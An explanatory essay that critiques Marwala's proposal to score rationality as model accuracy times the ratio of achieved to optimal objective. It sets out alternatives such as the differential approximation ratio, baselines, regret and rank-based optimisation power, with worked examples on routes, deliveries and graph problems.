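# Measuring the Rationality of Optimisation Procedures, and When the Measure Is Subjective

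## Rationality, optimisation and the proposal to score one by the other

Optimisation is the search for the option that does best by some stated standard, such as the shortest route between two towns or the cheapest diet with enough protein. Rationality, in the sense most common in economics and computer science, is the choice of good means to given ends. Both concern doing well by a goal, so success at optimisation is an obvious candidate for a measure of rationality. In *Can rationality be measured?* (2018), the engineer Tshilidzi Marwala proposed measuring a procedure's rationality by dividing the value it achieved by the best value possible. He held that this works only for a restricted class of problems, and in *Relative rationality* (2019) he concluded that the rationality of machines is subjective.

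In optimisation theory, an *objective* is a function that assigns each option a number to be made as large, or as small, as possible. For a driver, it might be the length of a route in kilometres. An *instance* is one particular problem with its own options and objective values, such as finding a route between a given start and destination on a given road map. A *search procedure* is any method that looks through the options of an instance and returns one of them. A person planning a route on a paper map and a satellite navigation system both run search procedures.

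The *global optimum* is the best objective value that any allowed option attains. A *local optimum* is the best value among nearby options. A route may be locally optimal because no small detour or shortcut would improve it, even though a quite different road over the hills is shorter. In a *convex problem*, every local optimum is also global. A ball rolling down a smooth bowl ends at the lowest point wherever it starts, but on ground with several hollows it may come to rest in a shallow one.

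According to the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), rationality requires consistent preferences in AI, economics and psychology, whereas in philosophy it requires preferences that a person reaches through justified reasoning. A score based on optimisation takes the ends as given, regardless of how the preferences arose. Regardless of what other people think of the scenery, someone who wants the most scenic road and finds it has chosen well by this standard.

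### Outcome and process

Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for decisions made with limited information and computing power. His 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguishes two ways of judging a decision. Behaviour is *substantively rational* when what the person does is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" under the conditions and constraints at hand. It is *procedurally rational* when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", which depends on how the person reached the decision.

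Simon's example is finding the cheapest adequate diet, given fixed prices, known food compositions and limits on nutrients and calories. This is a linear programme, a type of convex problem, and standard algorithms solve it. Given the goal and a definition of "adequate", only one diet is substantively rational. A student of procedural rationality would be less interested in the diet than in the method of finding it and how much computing that method needs.

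Simon argued that for some problems, a theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. One example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. Checking every tour would find the best one, but the number of tours grows so fast that Simon judged the calculation infeasible for any sizeable list. He made the same point about chess, where expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before choosing a move, and stop when they find one that is good enough.

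A single decision can meet one standard and fail the other. A driver who tosses a coin at every junction and happens to take the shortest route has made a substantively perfect trip by a bad procedure. A driver who plans carefully from a map printed before a new bridge opened has followed a good procedure but may take a longer route than necessary. Marwala cites Simon's distinction and describes his own approach, which examines the parts of a decision one at a time, as procedural. Yet the score he gives the search depends only on the value it achieved, so the coin-tosser would receive full marks on that one trip.

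### Marwala's formula

Marwala (2013), in *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making*, had earlier denied that any such number was possible, arguing that rationality is indivisible: "it is either there or absent." On this view, a man with a heart condition who consults both a cardiologist and an astrologer is irrational, not half rational. Marwala (2018) changed position in *The limit of artificial intelligence*, concluding that machines are not rational but can be more rational than humans, a comparison that requires rationality to have degrees.

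*Can rationality be measured?* proposes a way to measure degrees of rationality. Marwala defines rationality as the use of complete information, processed by a perfect biological or physical brain (a human brain or an AI system), in an optimised fashion. This definition gives three things to measure, namely the information, the model that processes it, and the optimisation. Marwala scores only the model and the optimisation, because one often cannot tell how imperfect the information is, and its defects are already reflected in the model's reduced accuracy.

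- The rationality of the model is its expected accuracy, which for an AI system one can estimate from validation data, meaning data that its builders use to check it.
- The rationality of the optimisation procedure is the ratio of the achieved objective to the global objective, that is, to the global optimum.

The overall rationality of a decision is their product:

overall rationality = model accuracy × (achieved objective ÷ global objective)

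Suppose a search procedure looks for the shortest route between two towns and returns one of 110 km, when the shortest allowed route is 100 km and the longest is 200 km. Marwala writes the ratio for a utility, which should be large. Applied literally to route length, it gives 110/100 = 1.1, which is higher than the 1 that the shortest route would score. For an objective that should be small, the fraction must be inverted. The *ratio score* is then 100/110 = 0.909, where 1 is a perfect score, and it does not depend on the length of the longest route. If the procedure uses a road model with an accuracy of 0.9, the overall rationality is 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818.

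Marwala restricts the formula to convex problems because it divides by the global optimum, and he holds that only in a convex problem can one be sure of having found it. (There are in fact other ways to be sure. Exact algorithms find shortest routes on ordinary road maps, where the options are separate roads and not points on a smooth surface.) On a convex problem, a sound method that runs to completion reaches the optimum and scores 1, so the product equals the accuracy of the model. Marwala half acknowledges this when he writes that for convex problems the accuracy of the model is "adequate to quantify rationality". The ratio then differs between procedures only when some of them stop early or work badly. Yet he rules it out for non-convex problems, where good procedures do get stuck at different distances from the optimum.

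### Whether the two scores multiply

Whether the decision captured about 82 per cent of what a perfect decision would have, as 0.818 suggests, depends on where the 110 km comes from. If it is an odometer reading from driving the route, and the true shortest route is 100 km, then the decision achieved 0.909 of the optimum. That figure already includes the effect of errors in the road model, so multiplying it by 0.9 counts them twice. If both distances come from the road model instead, 0.909 measures only the search, and the distance the driver will actually cover depends on which roads are wrong in the model.

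A single error in the road model can make a route unusable even when the score is high. Suppose nine tenths of the model's entries are correct, but it still contains a bridge that a flood swept away. A flawless search scores 1, so the product is 0.9, yet the search may well choose a route over the missing bridge, and the driver would not reach the destination by that route.

Better accuracy does not remove the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the model can be as accurate as one likes. The decision is the size of a treatment, from 0 to 1. The true payoff rises linearly from zero to a peak near the top of the range, then drops steeply back to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data from random trials fits a straight line through the origin. The fitted line keeps rising, so the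 treatment that maximises it is 1, where the true payoff is zero.

If the peak is at 0.99, the fitted line accounts for about 96 per cent of the variation in the payoffs, and at the chosen treatment it predicts a payoff equal to 99.5 per cent of the best actually available. If the 96 per cent counts as accuracy, Marwala's product is 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, even though the decision is worthless. Moving the peak still closer to 1 shrinks the average error towards zero but leaves the decision just as bad.

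Accuracy is an average over the cases in the data, but a search returns only the option with the best estimate, and an estimate can be the best partly because it is wrong. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if the estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate should on average be worth less than its estimate.

If three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, then each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With thirty such options the gap is about 2, so considering more options increases the disappointment. Real differences between the options reduce it, though less than the original paper reported. When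 the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing, which they call disciplined skepticism.

A disappointing result does not imply a bad choice, since with three equally worthless options no choice could have been better. The curse does distort the score if the assessor (whoever computes it) takes the achieved value from the same model that guided the search. This practice is common. In a search of the journal *Management Science* for 2015 to 2024, Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement, and 53 of them also used a model to calculate the improvement. The same team simulated the placement of refugees in cities, arranging the data so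 that no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent, in line with the 22 to 75 per cent in published studies of refugee placement. The simulation does not prove that the published gains are unreal, and one of the teams concerned has since established gains by a method that does not rely on a model.

A single accuracy figure of 0.9 also does not show how errors combine, which depends on the problem. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025) compares the true harm from a model's errors with an approximation that adds up the harm each error would do alone. The approximation was very close for scheduling jobs on a single machine and moderately off for the knapsack problem (packing the most value under a weight limit). It was badly off for shortest paths, the problem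 in the running example. Two errors that would each divert the route in the same way may do no more harm together than one alone, while other pairs reinforce each other.

A simulation in *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (van de Poll, 2026) allows a more direct check on the multiplication. An imaginary college has 389 affordable plans for changing its working practices. Van de Poll varied how many of them a search evaluates and, separately, whether the decision-maker knows two facts about how the changes interact. If the quality of information and the quality of search multiplied, learning those facts would raise the expected value of the chosen plan by the same percentage however thorough the search. The increase was 2.3 per cent when the search drew ten plans at random besides the status quo, 3.1 per cent with fifty, and only 0.3 per cent when the search covered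 every plan, because the exhaustive search had already found a plan that did well whatever the facts were. The scenario is hypothetical, but it still provides a counterexample to multiplication as a general formula.

Marwala multiplies scores, whereas machine-learning theorists add errors. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet split a trained predictor's excess error into three terms, which come from the limits of the chosen family of models, the finite sample of data, and stopping the optimisation before it is complete. They found that when computing time is scarce, stochastic methods, which adjust the model after each example, "yield the best generalization performance despite being the worst optimization algorithms". The rough steps these methods take leave time to process more examples. An engineer who raises the optimisation score may therefore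 lower the accuracy of the finished model, and so cannot improve the two independently.

Under a strong assumption, we can still bound how far a decision falls short of the true optimum when both the model and the search are imperfect. Suppose the model's value for every option is within ε of the true value, and the search comes within δ of the best value in the model. Then the decision falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε + δ. The model error counts twice because the model may undervalue the best option by ε and overvalue the chosen one by ε. If the road model gives every route's length to within 5 km, and the search comes within 10 km of the model's shortest route, the driver travels at most 20 km further than necessary. As van de Poll stresses, accuracy for every option is a demanding requirement, and an average error from validation data does not show that it is met.

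The guarantee does become a product when errors are percentages. *JointServe* (2026), a design for running several AI models on graphics processors with little memory, includes a proof of this for choosing what to keep in that memory. If each item's estimated value is within a fraction e of its true value, the true ratio is at least the ratio achieved in the model times (1 − e)/(1 + e). The same reasoning applies to routes. If the ratio in the model is 0.909 and the error on every route is at most 10 per cent, the true ratio is at least 0.909 × 0.9/1.1 = 0.744. This lower bound is below Marwala's 0.818, but the true ratio may lie anywhere between 0.744 and 1.

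Multiplying efficiencies is exactly right in some settings. Economists who study production split a firm's cost efficiency into technical efficiency (whether it uses more of its inputs than it needs) and allocative efficiency (whether it uses the cheapest mix). Say a firm spends 100, could make the same output for 90 by cutting all inputs in proportion, and could make it for 72 by changing the mix as well. Technical efficiency is 90/100 and allocative efficiency is 72/90. When they are multiplied, the 90 cancels and leaves 72/100, the cost efficiency. *Technical, allocative and overall efficiency* (Simar and Wilson, 2020) defines allocative efficiency as cost efficiency divided by technical efficiency, so the product always equals cost efficiency.

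One could rebuild Marwala's product this way, using true lengths throughout. Suppose the true shortest route is 100 km, the route that looks shortest in the road model is actually 125 km, and the search returns one that is actually 110 km. The factor for the model is 100/125 = 0.8, the factor for the search is 125/110 = 1.136, and they multiply to the correct 0.909. But the factor for the model is no longer its accuracy, and the factor for the search is above 1 because the search failed to find the model's shortest route and returned one that is actually shorter.

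### Four senses of "subjective"

In the 2018 paper, Marwala claims that for non-convex problems "rationality is subjective" and that without the global optimum it is "not possible to quantify" the rationality of the procedure. He treats these as the same claim, but their implications conflict. People could assign different values to a subjective quantity without any of them being mistaken, but they could not assign any value to a quantity that is impossible to quantify.

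The 2019 paper gives several grounds for calling machine rationality subjective: options can tie, somebody has to weigh competing goals, somebody has to trade the number of input variables against the complexity of the model, and the training data come from subjective humans. Marwala's only definition there covers just the ties. He writes that a machine decision is subjective when the choices have equal utility, so the machine has to choose at random. The other grounds need a different meaning of "subjective". Marwala's book *Rational Machines and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a chapter on each of the two questions and an appendix entitled "Subjectivity vs Relativity", a contrast that is a good place to begin.

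Hardly anyone disputes that rationality is relative to the agent's ends. The 110 km route scores 0.909 for a driver who wants the shortest route. For a driver who wants the quickest, the objective is travel time, which has a different optimum, and the same route may score 0.7 or 1. Under Simon's definition, substantive rationality depends on the actor only through the actor's goals, and the environment determines the rest. The score therefore doesn't depend on the assessor's judgement, and if two assessors agree on what the driver wants but reach different ratio scores, at least one of them has made an arithmetic error.

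Of the things people call subjective in this field, a score that depends on the assessor's free choice has the best claim to the word. Even when the driver's goal, the map and the route are settled, Marwala's formula requires the accuracy of the road model, and he does not specify how to measure it. Suppose 90 per cent of the roads in the model have the correct length, but the total error in kilometres is only 3 per cent of the network. One assessor could multiply by 0.9 and get 0.818, while another could multiply by 0.97 and get 0.882. No fact about the driver or the roads determines which measure is preferable, although the purpose of the assessment may.

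A value can be unknown without being subjective. Suppose 110 km is the shortest route anyone has found, but no one has proved that it is the shortest possible. The list of routes is finite, so a shortest one exists and the ratio has a definite value. People may guess at it differently, but at most one of the guesses is right. The same is true of large travelling-salesman problems as Simon described them, and of the non-convex problems that Marwala calls subjective. Marwala compares them to number theory, "where we do not know the highest prime number for sure". The comparison fails because Euclid proved that there is no highest prime, whereas a shortest route does exist. Marwala's argument from the complexity of models also largely concerns unknown values rather than subjective ones. Once somebody has defined a good prediction, there is a correct answer to how many input variables give the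 best predictions on fresh data, even if it is hard to find.

The argument from training data covers two cases. Data that people produce may reflect their goals, as when a navigation system learns from drivers who like to avoid motorways, and the resulting choices are then relative to those goals. The data may also reflect people's mistakes about how long the roads are, which are errors in the model no matter who made them.

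Finally, a tie leaves the decision open but still gives a definite score. If two routes are both exactly 100 km long, the goal of a short trip gives the driver no reason to prefer one, so a coin toss is as good a way to decide as any, and either route scores 1.

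## Whether dividing by the optimum gives a meaningful number

If the shortest route is 100 km, a 110 km route has a ratio score of 0.909 in either kilometres or miles, because the conversion factor cancels. The ratio of two Celsius or Fahrenheit temperatures is not a fact about the weather, because each scale's zero is a convention. For example, the ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which have a ratio of 1.36.

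The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by type, in a scheme that Thomas (2019), in *Mathematization, Not Measurement*, criticises but describes as still widely used. On a *ratio scale*, such as length, mass or money, zero means none of the thing, and only the unit is a matter of convention. On an *interval scale*, such as Celsius temperature, both the unit and the zero are conventions. On an *ordinal scale* only the order of the numbers carries information, as with places in a race. (Stevens's remaining type, the nominal scale, consists of mere labels.)

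Pekeč (1996), in *Hypergraph Optimization Problems*, informally calls a statement about measurements meaningful if its truth does not depend on which acceptable way of measuring one uses. "This route is 10 per cent longer than that one" is meaningful in this sense, but "today is twice as hot as yesterday" is not. Comparisons of differences are also meaningful on an interval scale. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 15 °C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

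Marwala defines his ratio for utilities, which are on an interval scale in standard utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The choices determine that function only up to a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each.

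Suppose a driver's utilities for routes of 100, 110 and 200 km are 10, 9 and 0. Adding 100 to each gives 110, 109 and 100. This doesn't change which of any two gambles has the higher expected utility, so no choice by the driver could show which list is right. But the ratio score of the 110 km route rises from 0.9 to 0.991. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) puts it, "only ratios of differences in utility are real."

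### The same route at different fees

A ratio of profits can be a poor guide to how well a procedure searched, even though money has a natural zero. Suppose the driver delivers a parcel for a fixed fee, and driving costs 1 euro per kilometre. The profit in euros is the fee minus the route's length in kilometres, so the shortest route is the most profitable.

The procedure looks through the same roads and returns the same 110 km route in all three of the following cases, but its score changes with the fee. At a fee of 150 euros, the route earns 40 euros and the best route would earn 50, so the score is 0.80. At a fee of 1,000 euros, the profits are 890 and 900, and the score is 0.989. At a fee of 105 euros, the driver loses 5 euros where the best route would have earned 5, and the score is −1.

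At a fee of 100 euros the best profit is zero, so the ratio is undefined. At 90 euros every route loses money and longer routes get higher scores, with 2 for the 110 km route and 11 for the 200 km route. As long as the best profit is positive, shorter routes get higher scores, so the ratio ranks the routes for a single delivery correctly. It is less reliable for comparing different deliveries. A driver who takes a 101 km route for a fee of 150 euros scores 49/50 = 0.98, which is lower than the 0.989 for taking a 110 km route for a fee of 1,000 euros.

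Replacing division with another formula of the same two numbers does not help. Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure*, treated problems as equivalent when an affine transformation turns one objective into the other. They required that a better option get a better score and that an affine change of the objective leave the score unchanged. According to the survey by Ausiello and Paschos (2005), *Differential approximation*, Demange and Paschos proved that no measure computed from just two numbers, such as the achieved and optimal values, can meet both requirements.

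If the achieved profit is 40 and the best possible is 50, multiplying every profit by 5 and subtracting 200 leaves the best at 50 but changes the achieved profit to 0. A score that depends only on these two values and is unaffected by affine changes must therefore be the same for 40 out of 50 as for 0 out of 50, although 40 is plainly better. Other affine changes that keep the optimum at 50 can turn any lower profit into any other lower profit, so such a score can only distinguish optimal results from suboptimal ones.

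### One problem under two names

An assessor could decline to stretch and shift an objective that already has a sensible zero. But Demange and Paschos were concerned with tasks that have two sensible zeros, and their main example comes from graph theory. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges.

Suppose a museum's corridors meet at 100 junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that meets there. A *vertex cover* is a set of junctions where guards could together watch every corridor, and the objective is to use as few guards as possible. An *independent set* is a set of junctions with no corridor between any two of them, and the objective is to make it as large as possible. If the guards form a vertex cover, the junctions without a guard form an independent set, because a corridor between two of them would be unwatched.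 The size of the independent set is 100 minus the number of guards, so a procedure that solves one problem also solves the other.

Suppose a network has 100 junctions and its smallest vertex cover has 50, so its largest independent set also has 50. A procedure that puts a guard at every junction scores 50/100 = 0.5 as a method for vertex cover. As a method for independent set, it returns the empty set and scores 0/50 = 0. With a cover of 60 guards, the scores are 0.83 and 0.80, so the gap is widest for the worst answers.

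A score of 0.5 is also what a well-known algorithm for vertex cover guarantees. It repeatedly picks a corridor that has no guard at either end and places one at both ends. Any cover needs a guard on at least one end of each of those corridors, so the algorithm never uses more than twice the minimum. But in almost any graph, Ausiello and Paschos point out, one can pick corridors that between them touch every vertex. The algorithm may then put guards everywhere, which takes no algorithm at all. Demange and Paschos (1999), in *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, call the asymmetry between the two problems embarrassing, because no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the largest independent set unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt it.)

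### Measuring from the worst option

Since ratios of differences survive an affine change, a third value to measure from solves the problem. Demange and Paschos chose the worst value that any allowed option attains. The *differential ratio* is the share of the distance from the worst value to the best that the procedure covered:

differential ratio = (worst − achieved) ÷ (worst − best)

If the longest allowed route is 200 km, the 110 km route scores (200 − 110)/(200 − 100) = 0.90. The formula needs no inversion for an objective that should be large, because both differences then change sign. Adding a constant to every value makes no difference, since it cancels in the subtractions, and a change of unit cancels in the division. The score is therefore the same for every fee:

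| Fee (euros) | Worst profit | Achieved profit | Best profit | Ratio score | Differential ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 890 | 900 | 0.989 | 0.90 |
| 150 | −50 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 105 | −95 | −5 | 5 | −1 | 0.90 |

The two museum problems now give the same scores as well. Sixty guards score (100 − 60)/(100 − 50) = 0.80 as a vertex cover, and the 40 junctions without guards also score 0.80 as an independent set. Placing a guard at every junction scores 0 in both problems.

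Demange and Paschos describe a method with a differential ratio of 0.9 as 0.9 like the most intelligent algorithm and 0.1 like the most stupid one. They admit this is loose, but the arithmetic behind it is exact. If the best route is 100 km and the worst is 200 km, a 110 km route has a ratio of 0.9 because 110 = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200. For a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the ratio can also be read as a probability. A driver whose utility falls linearly with distance would be indifferent between the 110 km route for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best route and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. One could therefore find the ratio by offering the driver such gambles, without writing down a utility.

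*Completeness in differential approximation classes*, by Ausiello, Bazgan and colleagues, dates the measure to 1977, but nobody used it systematically until the mid-1990s.

### Problems that change places

Computer scientists often call an optimisation problem easy or hard to approximate according to the score that some fast algorithm can guarantee on every instance, so the label depends on the measure. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the vertices with as few colours as possible so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Under the ratio score, this is among the hardest problems to approximate, because on standard assumptions about computation no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed score above zero. Under the differential ratio, a fast algorithm guarantees 289/360, or about 0.80.

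The worst colouring gives every vertex its own colour, so the differential ratio measures the colours saved. If a graph with 100 vertices needs only 3 colours and a procedure uses 22, the procedure's ratio score is 3/22 = 0.14. But it has saved 78 of a possible 97 colours, so its differential ratio is 0.80.

Vertex cover, by contrast, becomes harder to approximate under the differential ratio. It has a guarantee of 0.5 under the ratio score, but under the differential ratio it is exactly as hard as independent set, and no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share unless P = NP. Changing the score does not change how hard it is to find the exact optimum in either problem.

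As with colouring, the travelling-salesman problem has a better guarantee under the differential ratio than under the ratio score. With arbitrary distances between cities, no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful ratio score unless P = NP, but Ausiello and Paschos report a guaranteed differential ratio of 2/3. The two measures also respond differently when distances change. Every tour of ten cities has ten legs, so adding 20 km to every leg lengthens every tour by 200 km. The best tour is still the best and every differential ratio stays the same, but the ratio score of every suboptimal tour rises.

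This works only because the tours have the same number of legs. If a driver is choosing between a route with two legs of 50 km and a single road of 110 km, adding 20 km to each leg makes the totals 140 and 130 km, and the single road becomes the better choice. The addition has created a new problem, so we shouldn't expect any measure to stay the same.

Affine invariance alone doesn't show that the differential ratio is the better measure of a colouring. If the colours stand for radio frequencies that a network must rent, 22 frequencies cost more than seven times as much as 3, and a score of 0.14 describes the waste well. The differential ratio is 0.80 mostly because it compares the plan with one that no engineer would propose. If the network instead owns 100 frequencies and wants to sell as many as possible, the relevant figure is the 78 it sells out of a possible 97.

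### The cost of the worst option, and other baselines

The differential ratio requires the worst value as well as the optimum. For some problems the worst value is obvious. The worst vertex cover, for example, contains every vertex. In the travelling-salesman problem, the worst option is the longest tour, which is as hard to find as the shortest, so the assessor has two hard problems to solve instead of one.

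The worst value also depends on rules that may have little to do with the search. The longest allowed route is 200 km only because the rules limit detours. If they allowed routes of up to 1,100 km, the 110 km route would score 990/1,000 = 0.99, and if the driver could go round in circles for ever, there would be no worst route. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports the same weakness in a different measure that takes the worst outcome as its zero. Someone could change the result almost at will by adding an imaginary outcome with an enormous negative utility, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

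A narrow range of values causes the opposite trouble. Ausiello and Paschos describe the problem of finding the smallest independent set to which no further vertex can be added. One can turn any logical puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables into a graph where every such set has either *n* or *n* + 1 members, and finding a set with *n* members solves the puzzle. With 100 variables, a procedure that returns a set of 101 when one of 100 exists has a ratio score of 0.990 and a differential ratio of 0. The larger set costs only 1 per cent extra for someone who pays by the member, but the procedure has failed if the aim is to solve the puzzle. Ausiello, Bazgan and colleagues put the independent-set problem in a separate class, where no fast algorithm can guarantee any differential ratio above zero unless P = NP.

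The worst option is only one possible baseline. Putting any other reference value in its place gives

score = (baseline − achieved) ÷ (baseline − best)

If a route chosen at random would be 150 km on average, the 110 km route scores 40/50 = 0.80 against that baseline. If the baseline is instead the driver's usual route of 120 km, the 110 km route scores 10/20 = 0.50. A result worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

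Each delivery fee sets a baseline of this kind. With a fee of 150 euros, profit is zero on a 150 km route, so dividing the driver's profit by the optimal profit gives 0.80, the same as measuring from a 150 km route. With a fee of 105 euros, profit is zero on a 105 km route, so the driver who took 110 km scores below zero.

The choice of baseline can change how good a result looks, as in the maximum satisfiability problem. An instance is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the goal is to choose truth values that satisfy as many conditions as possible. If each condition mentions three different variables, tossing a coin for every variable satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of truth values its variables can take.

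Suppose there are 800 conditions. The best choice satisfies all of them, the worst satisfies 600, choosing by coin toss satisfies 700 on average, and a procedure satisfies 720. The procedure's ratio score is 720/800 = 0.90. Its score is 120/200 = 0.60 when measured from the worst choice, and 20/100 = 0.20 when measured from the coin-toss average.

A deterministic algorithm can always match the coin-toss average. Escoffier and Paschos (2004), in *Differential approximation of min sat, max sat and related problems*, describe the standard one, which sets the variables one at a time, giving each the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied conditions. This guarantees a ratio score of at least 7/8 on instances of this type, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. They also show that under the differential ratio, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share for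 maximum satisfiability in general, where conditions may be of any length. A coin-toss average is a natural zero for measuring how much a search improves on luck, but its value depends on how options are drawn at random.

With any of these baselines, an affine change of utility leaves the score the same as long as one transforms the baseline too, so invariance gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. More elaborate formulas do little to avoid the choice. If the score of a gamble must be the average of the scores of its outcomes, then the score must increase linearly with utility, and the assessor still has to decide which utility scores 0 and which scores 1. Two assessors who choose different baselines may reach different scores without either making a mistake, though the purpose of the assessment often determines which baseline to use. For example, a haulage firm deciding whether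 to replace its route planner should use its current routes as the baseline.

### Regret

An assessor can avoid choosing a baseline by subtracting instead of dividing. *Regret*, which Ausiello and Paschos call the deviation, is the difference between the optimal value and the achieved value. The regret of the 110 km route is 10 km. In the delivery example, the regret is 10 euros whether the fee is 1,000, 150 or 105, because the fee cancels out.

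Regret still depends on the unit, since 10 km is also 10,000 m, so it does not contradict Demange and Paschos's result even though it uses only the achieved and optimal values. For lengths and money, this is not a problem as long as the assessor states the unit, and a driver may learn more from "10 km too far" than from any score between 0 and 1. A regret of 10 units of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, by contrast, means nothing by itself. One can say that a person lost twice as much utility from one mistake as from another, but not that they lost twice as much as somebody else did, because each person's utility has its own arbitrary unit.

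The differential ratio removes the unit from regret by dividing it by the largest possible regret and subtracting the result from 1. A regret of 10 km, when the largest possible is 100 km, gives 0.90. Without a division like this, an unnecessary 10 km counts the same on a trip across town as on a trip across a continent. Even so, differences are often the better starting point for utilities, and a measure of rationality published in 2026 for reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn from rewards) uses them.

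### Scoring by rank

All the measures so far assume that the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful. Sometimes a person can say which of two roads is more scenic but not by how much. The objective is then only ordinal, though a score can still use the order.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of this kind. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and compares that number with the number of all possible outcomes:

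optimisation power = log₂(number of outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

The result is in bits, and each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. A travelling salesman with ten cities has 181,440 different tours, ignoring starting point and direction. A procedure that finds the 19th best scores log₂(181,440/19) ≈ 13.2 bits, compared with 17.5 bits for the best tour. A tour picked at random scores about 1.4 bits on average.

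*Domination analysis*, a branch of combinatorial optimisation, uses a similar measure without the logarithm. It counts the options that a method's answer is certain to match or beat. The 19th best tour matches or beats 181,422 tours, or 99.99 per cent of them. It has about three quarters of the available bits, because the logarithm spreads out the top of the ranking. Moving from second place to first adds one bit, as much as moving from the middle of the ranking to the top quarter.

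A route's rank stays the same under any change to the objective that keeps the routes in the same order. If the driver's objective were the square of the length, the values for the best, achieved and worst routes would be 10,000, 12,100 and 40,000. The ratio score would fall from 0.909 to 0.826 and the differential ratio would rise from 0.90 to 0.93, but the 110 km route would keep its rank.

In exchange, the assessor needs a way to count outcomes as well as rank them, as Yudkowsky states. If the driver has four routes and takes the second best, the choice scores log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. If the map also lists 1,020 routes with pointless laps of the ring road, all worse than the route taken, the same choice scores log₂(1,024/2) = 9 bits.

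Readers made this objection in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. One noted that compressing the human genome is probably no harder when searching programs of up to 10 gigabytes rather than 1 gigabyte, although there are vastly more possible programs. Another compared two tasks that both require an output of 10 million binary digits. In one task, all the digits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although writing the song takes far more intelligence.

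Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string seems easy because people immediately see a short program that produces it. It would be the harder target for a searcher who could only try strings at random and learn whether each had passed. On this view, the measure gives the improbability of the result under blind search, and any measure of how impressive the result is must build on that. The number then has a meaning, but it is much less useful as a score for procedures, since real procedures seldom search blindly.

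When outcomes form a continuum, or some are likelier than others, probabilities replace counts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody were optimising. A score of two bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. A commenter on that article argued that finding the correct default distribution is the entire problem. For example, a driver who turns at random at every junction is more likely to end up on some routes than on others, so this default gives different scores from picking a route at random from a list. Choosing a distribution here takes the place of choosing a baseline for the differential ratio.

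Rank also leaves out how much better one option is than another. If the routes are 100, 110 and 200 km long, the second best is almost as short as the best. If they are 100, 190 and 200 km long, it is almost as long as the worst. The second-best route scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits in both cases, but its differential ratio is 0.90 in the first and 0.10 in the second.

The same loss of information makes averaging bits risky. With routes of 100, 110 and 200 km, a procedure that always returns the 110 km route scores 0.58 bits per trip. A procedure that returns the best route half the time and the worst route the other half scores 1.58 bits or 0 bits, an average of 0.79. The second procedure has the higher average in bits even though its routes average 150 km.

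*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises a related difficulty about a process that passes through many states over time. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the least preferred upwards and adding the numbers "feels like an unjustified hack", because the order does not imply that the steps are equal. The remaining option is to use a quantile, such as the median or the worst state along the way, which the assessor must also choose.

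### When the plain ratio is sound

The ratio score has a definite meaning when the objective is on a ratio scale. Route length has a real zero, so a score of 0.909 means that the driver covered 10 per cent more distance than necessary. If fuel use is proportional to distance, the trip also took 10 per cent more fuel than necessary. Calculating the score does not require a worst route or a random guess for comparison.

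When the objective is to be maximised, the ratio is soundest if zero is also the worst possible value. The ratio score and the differential ratio are then equal, as Ausiello and Paschos observe. This holds for the independent set problem, where the worst solution is the empty set, which has size zero. The ratio is also meaningful for profit when staying at home is a real option that earns nothing and the firm wants to know what share of the possible gain it captured. With a fee of 105 euros, a score of −1 then correctly means that the driver lost as much as the best route would have earned. For a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the ratio is meaningful only after someone has chosen which outcome counts as zero, and it then measures performance against that baseline.

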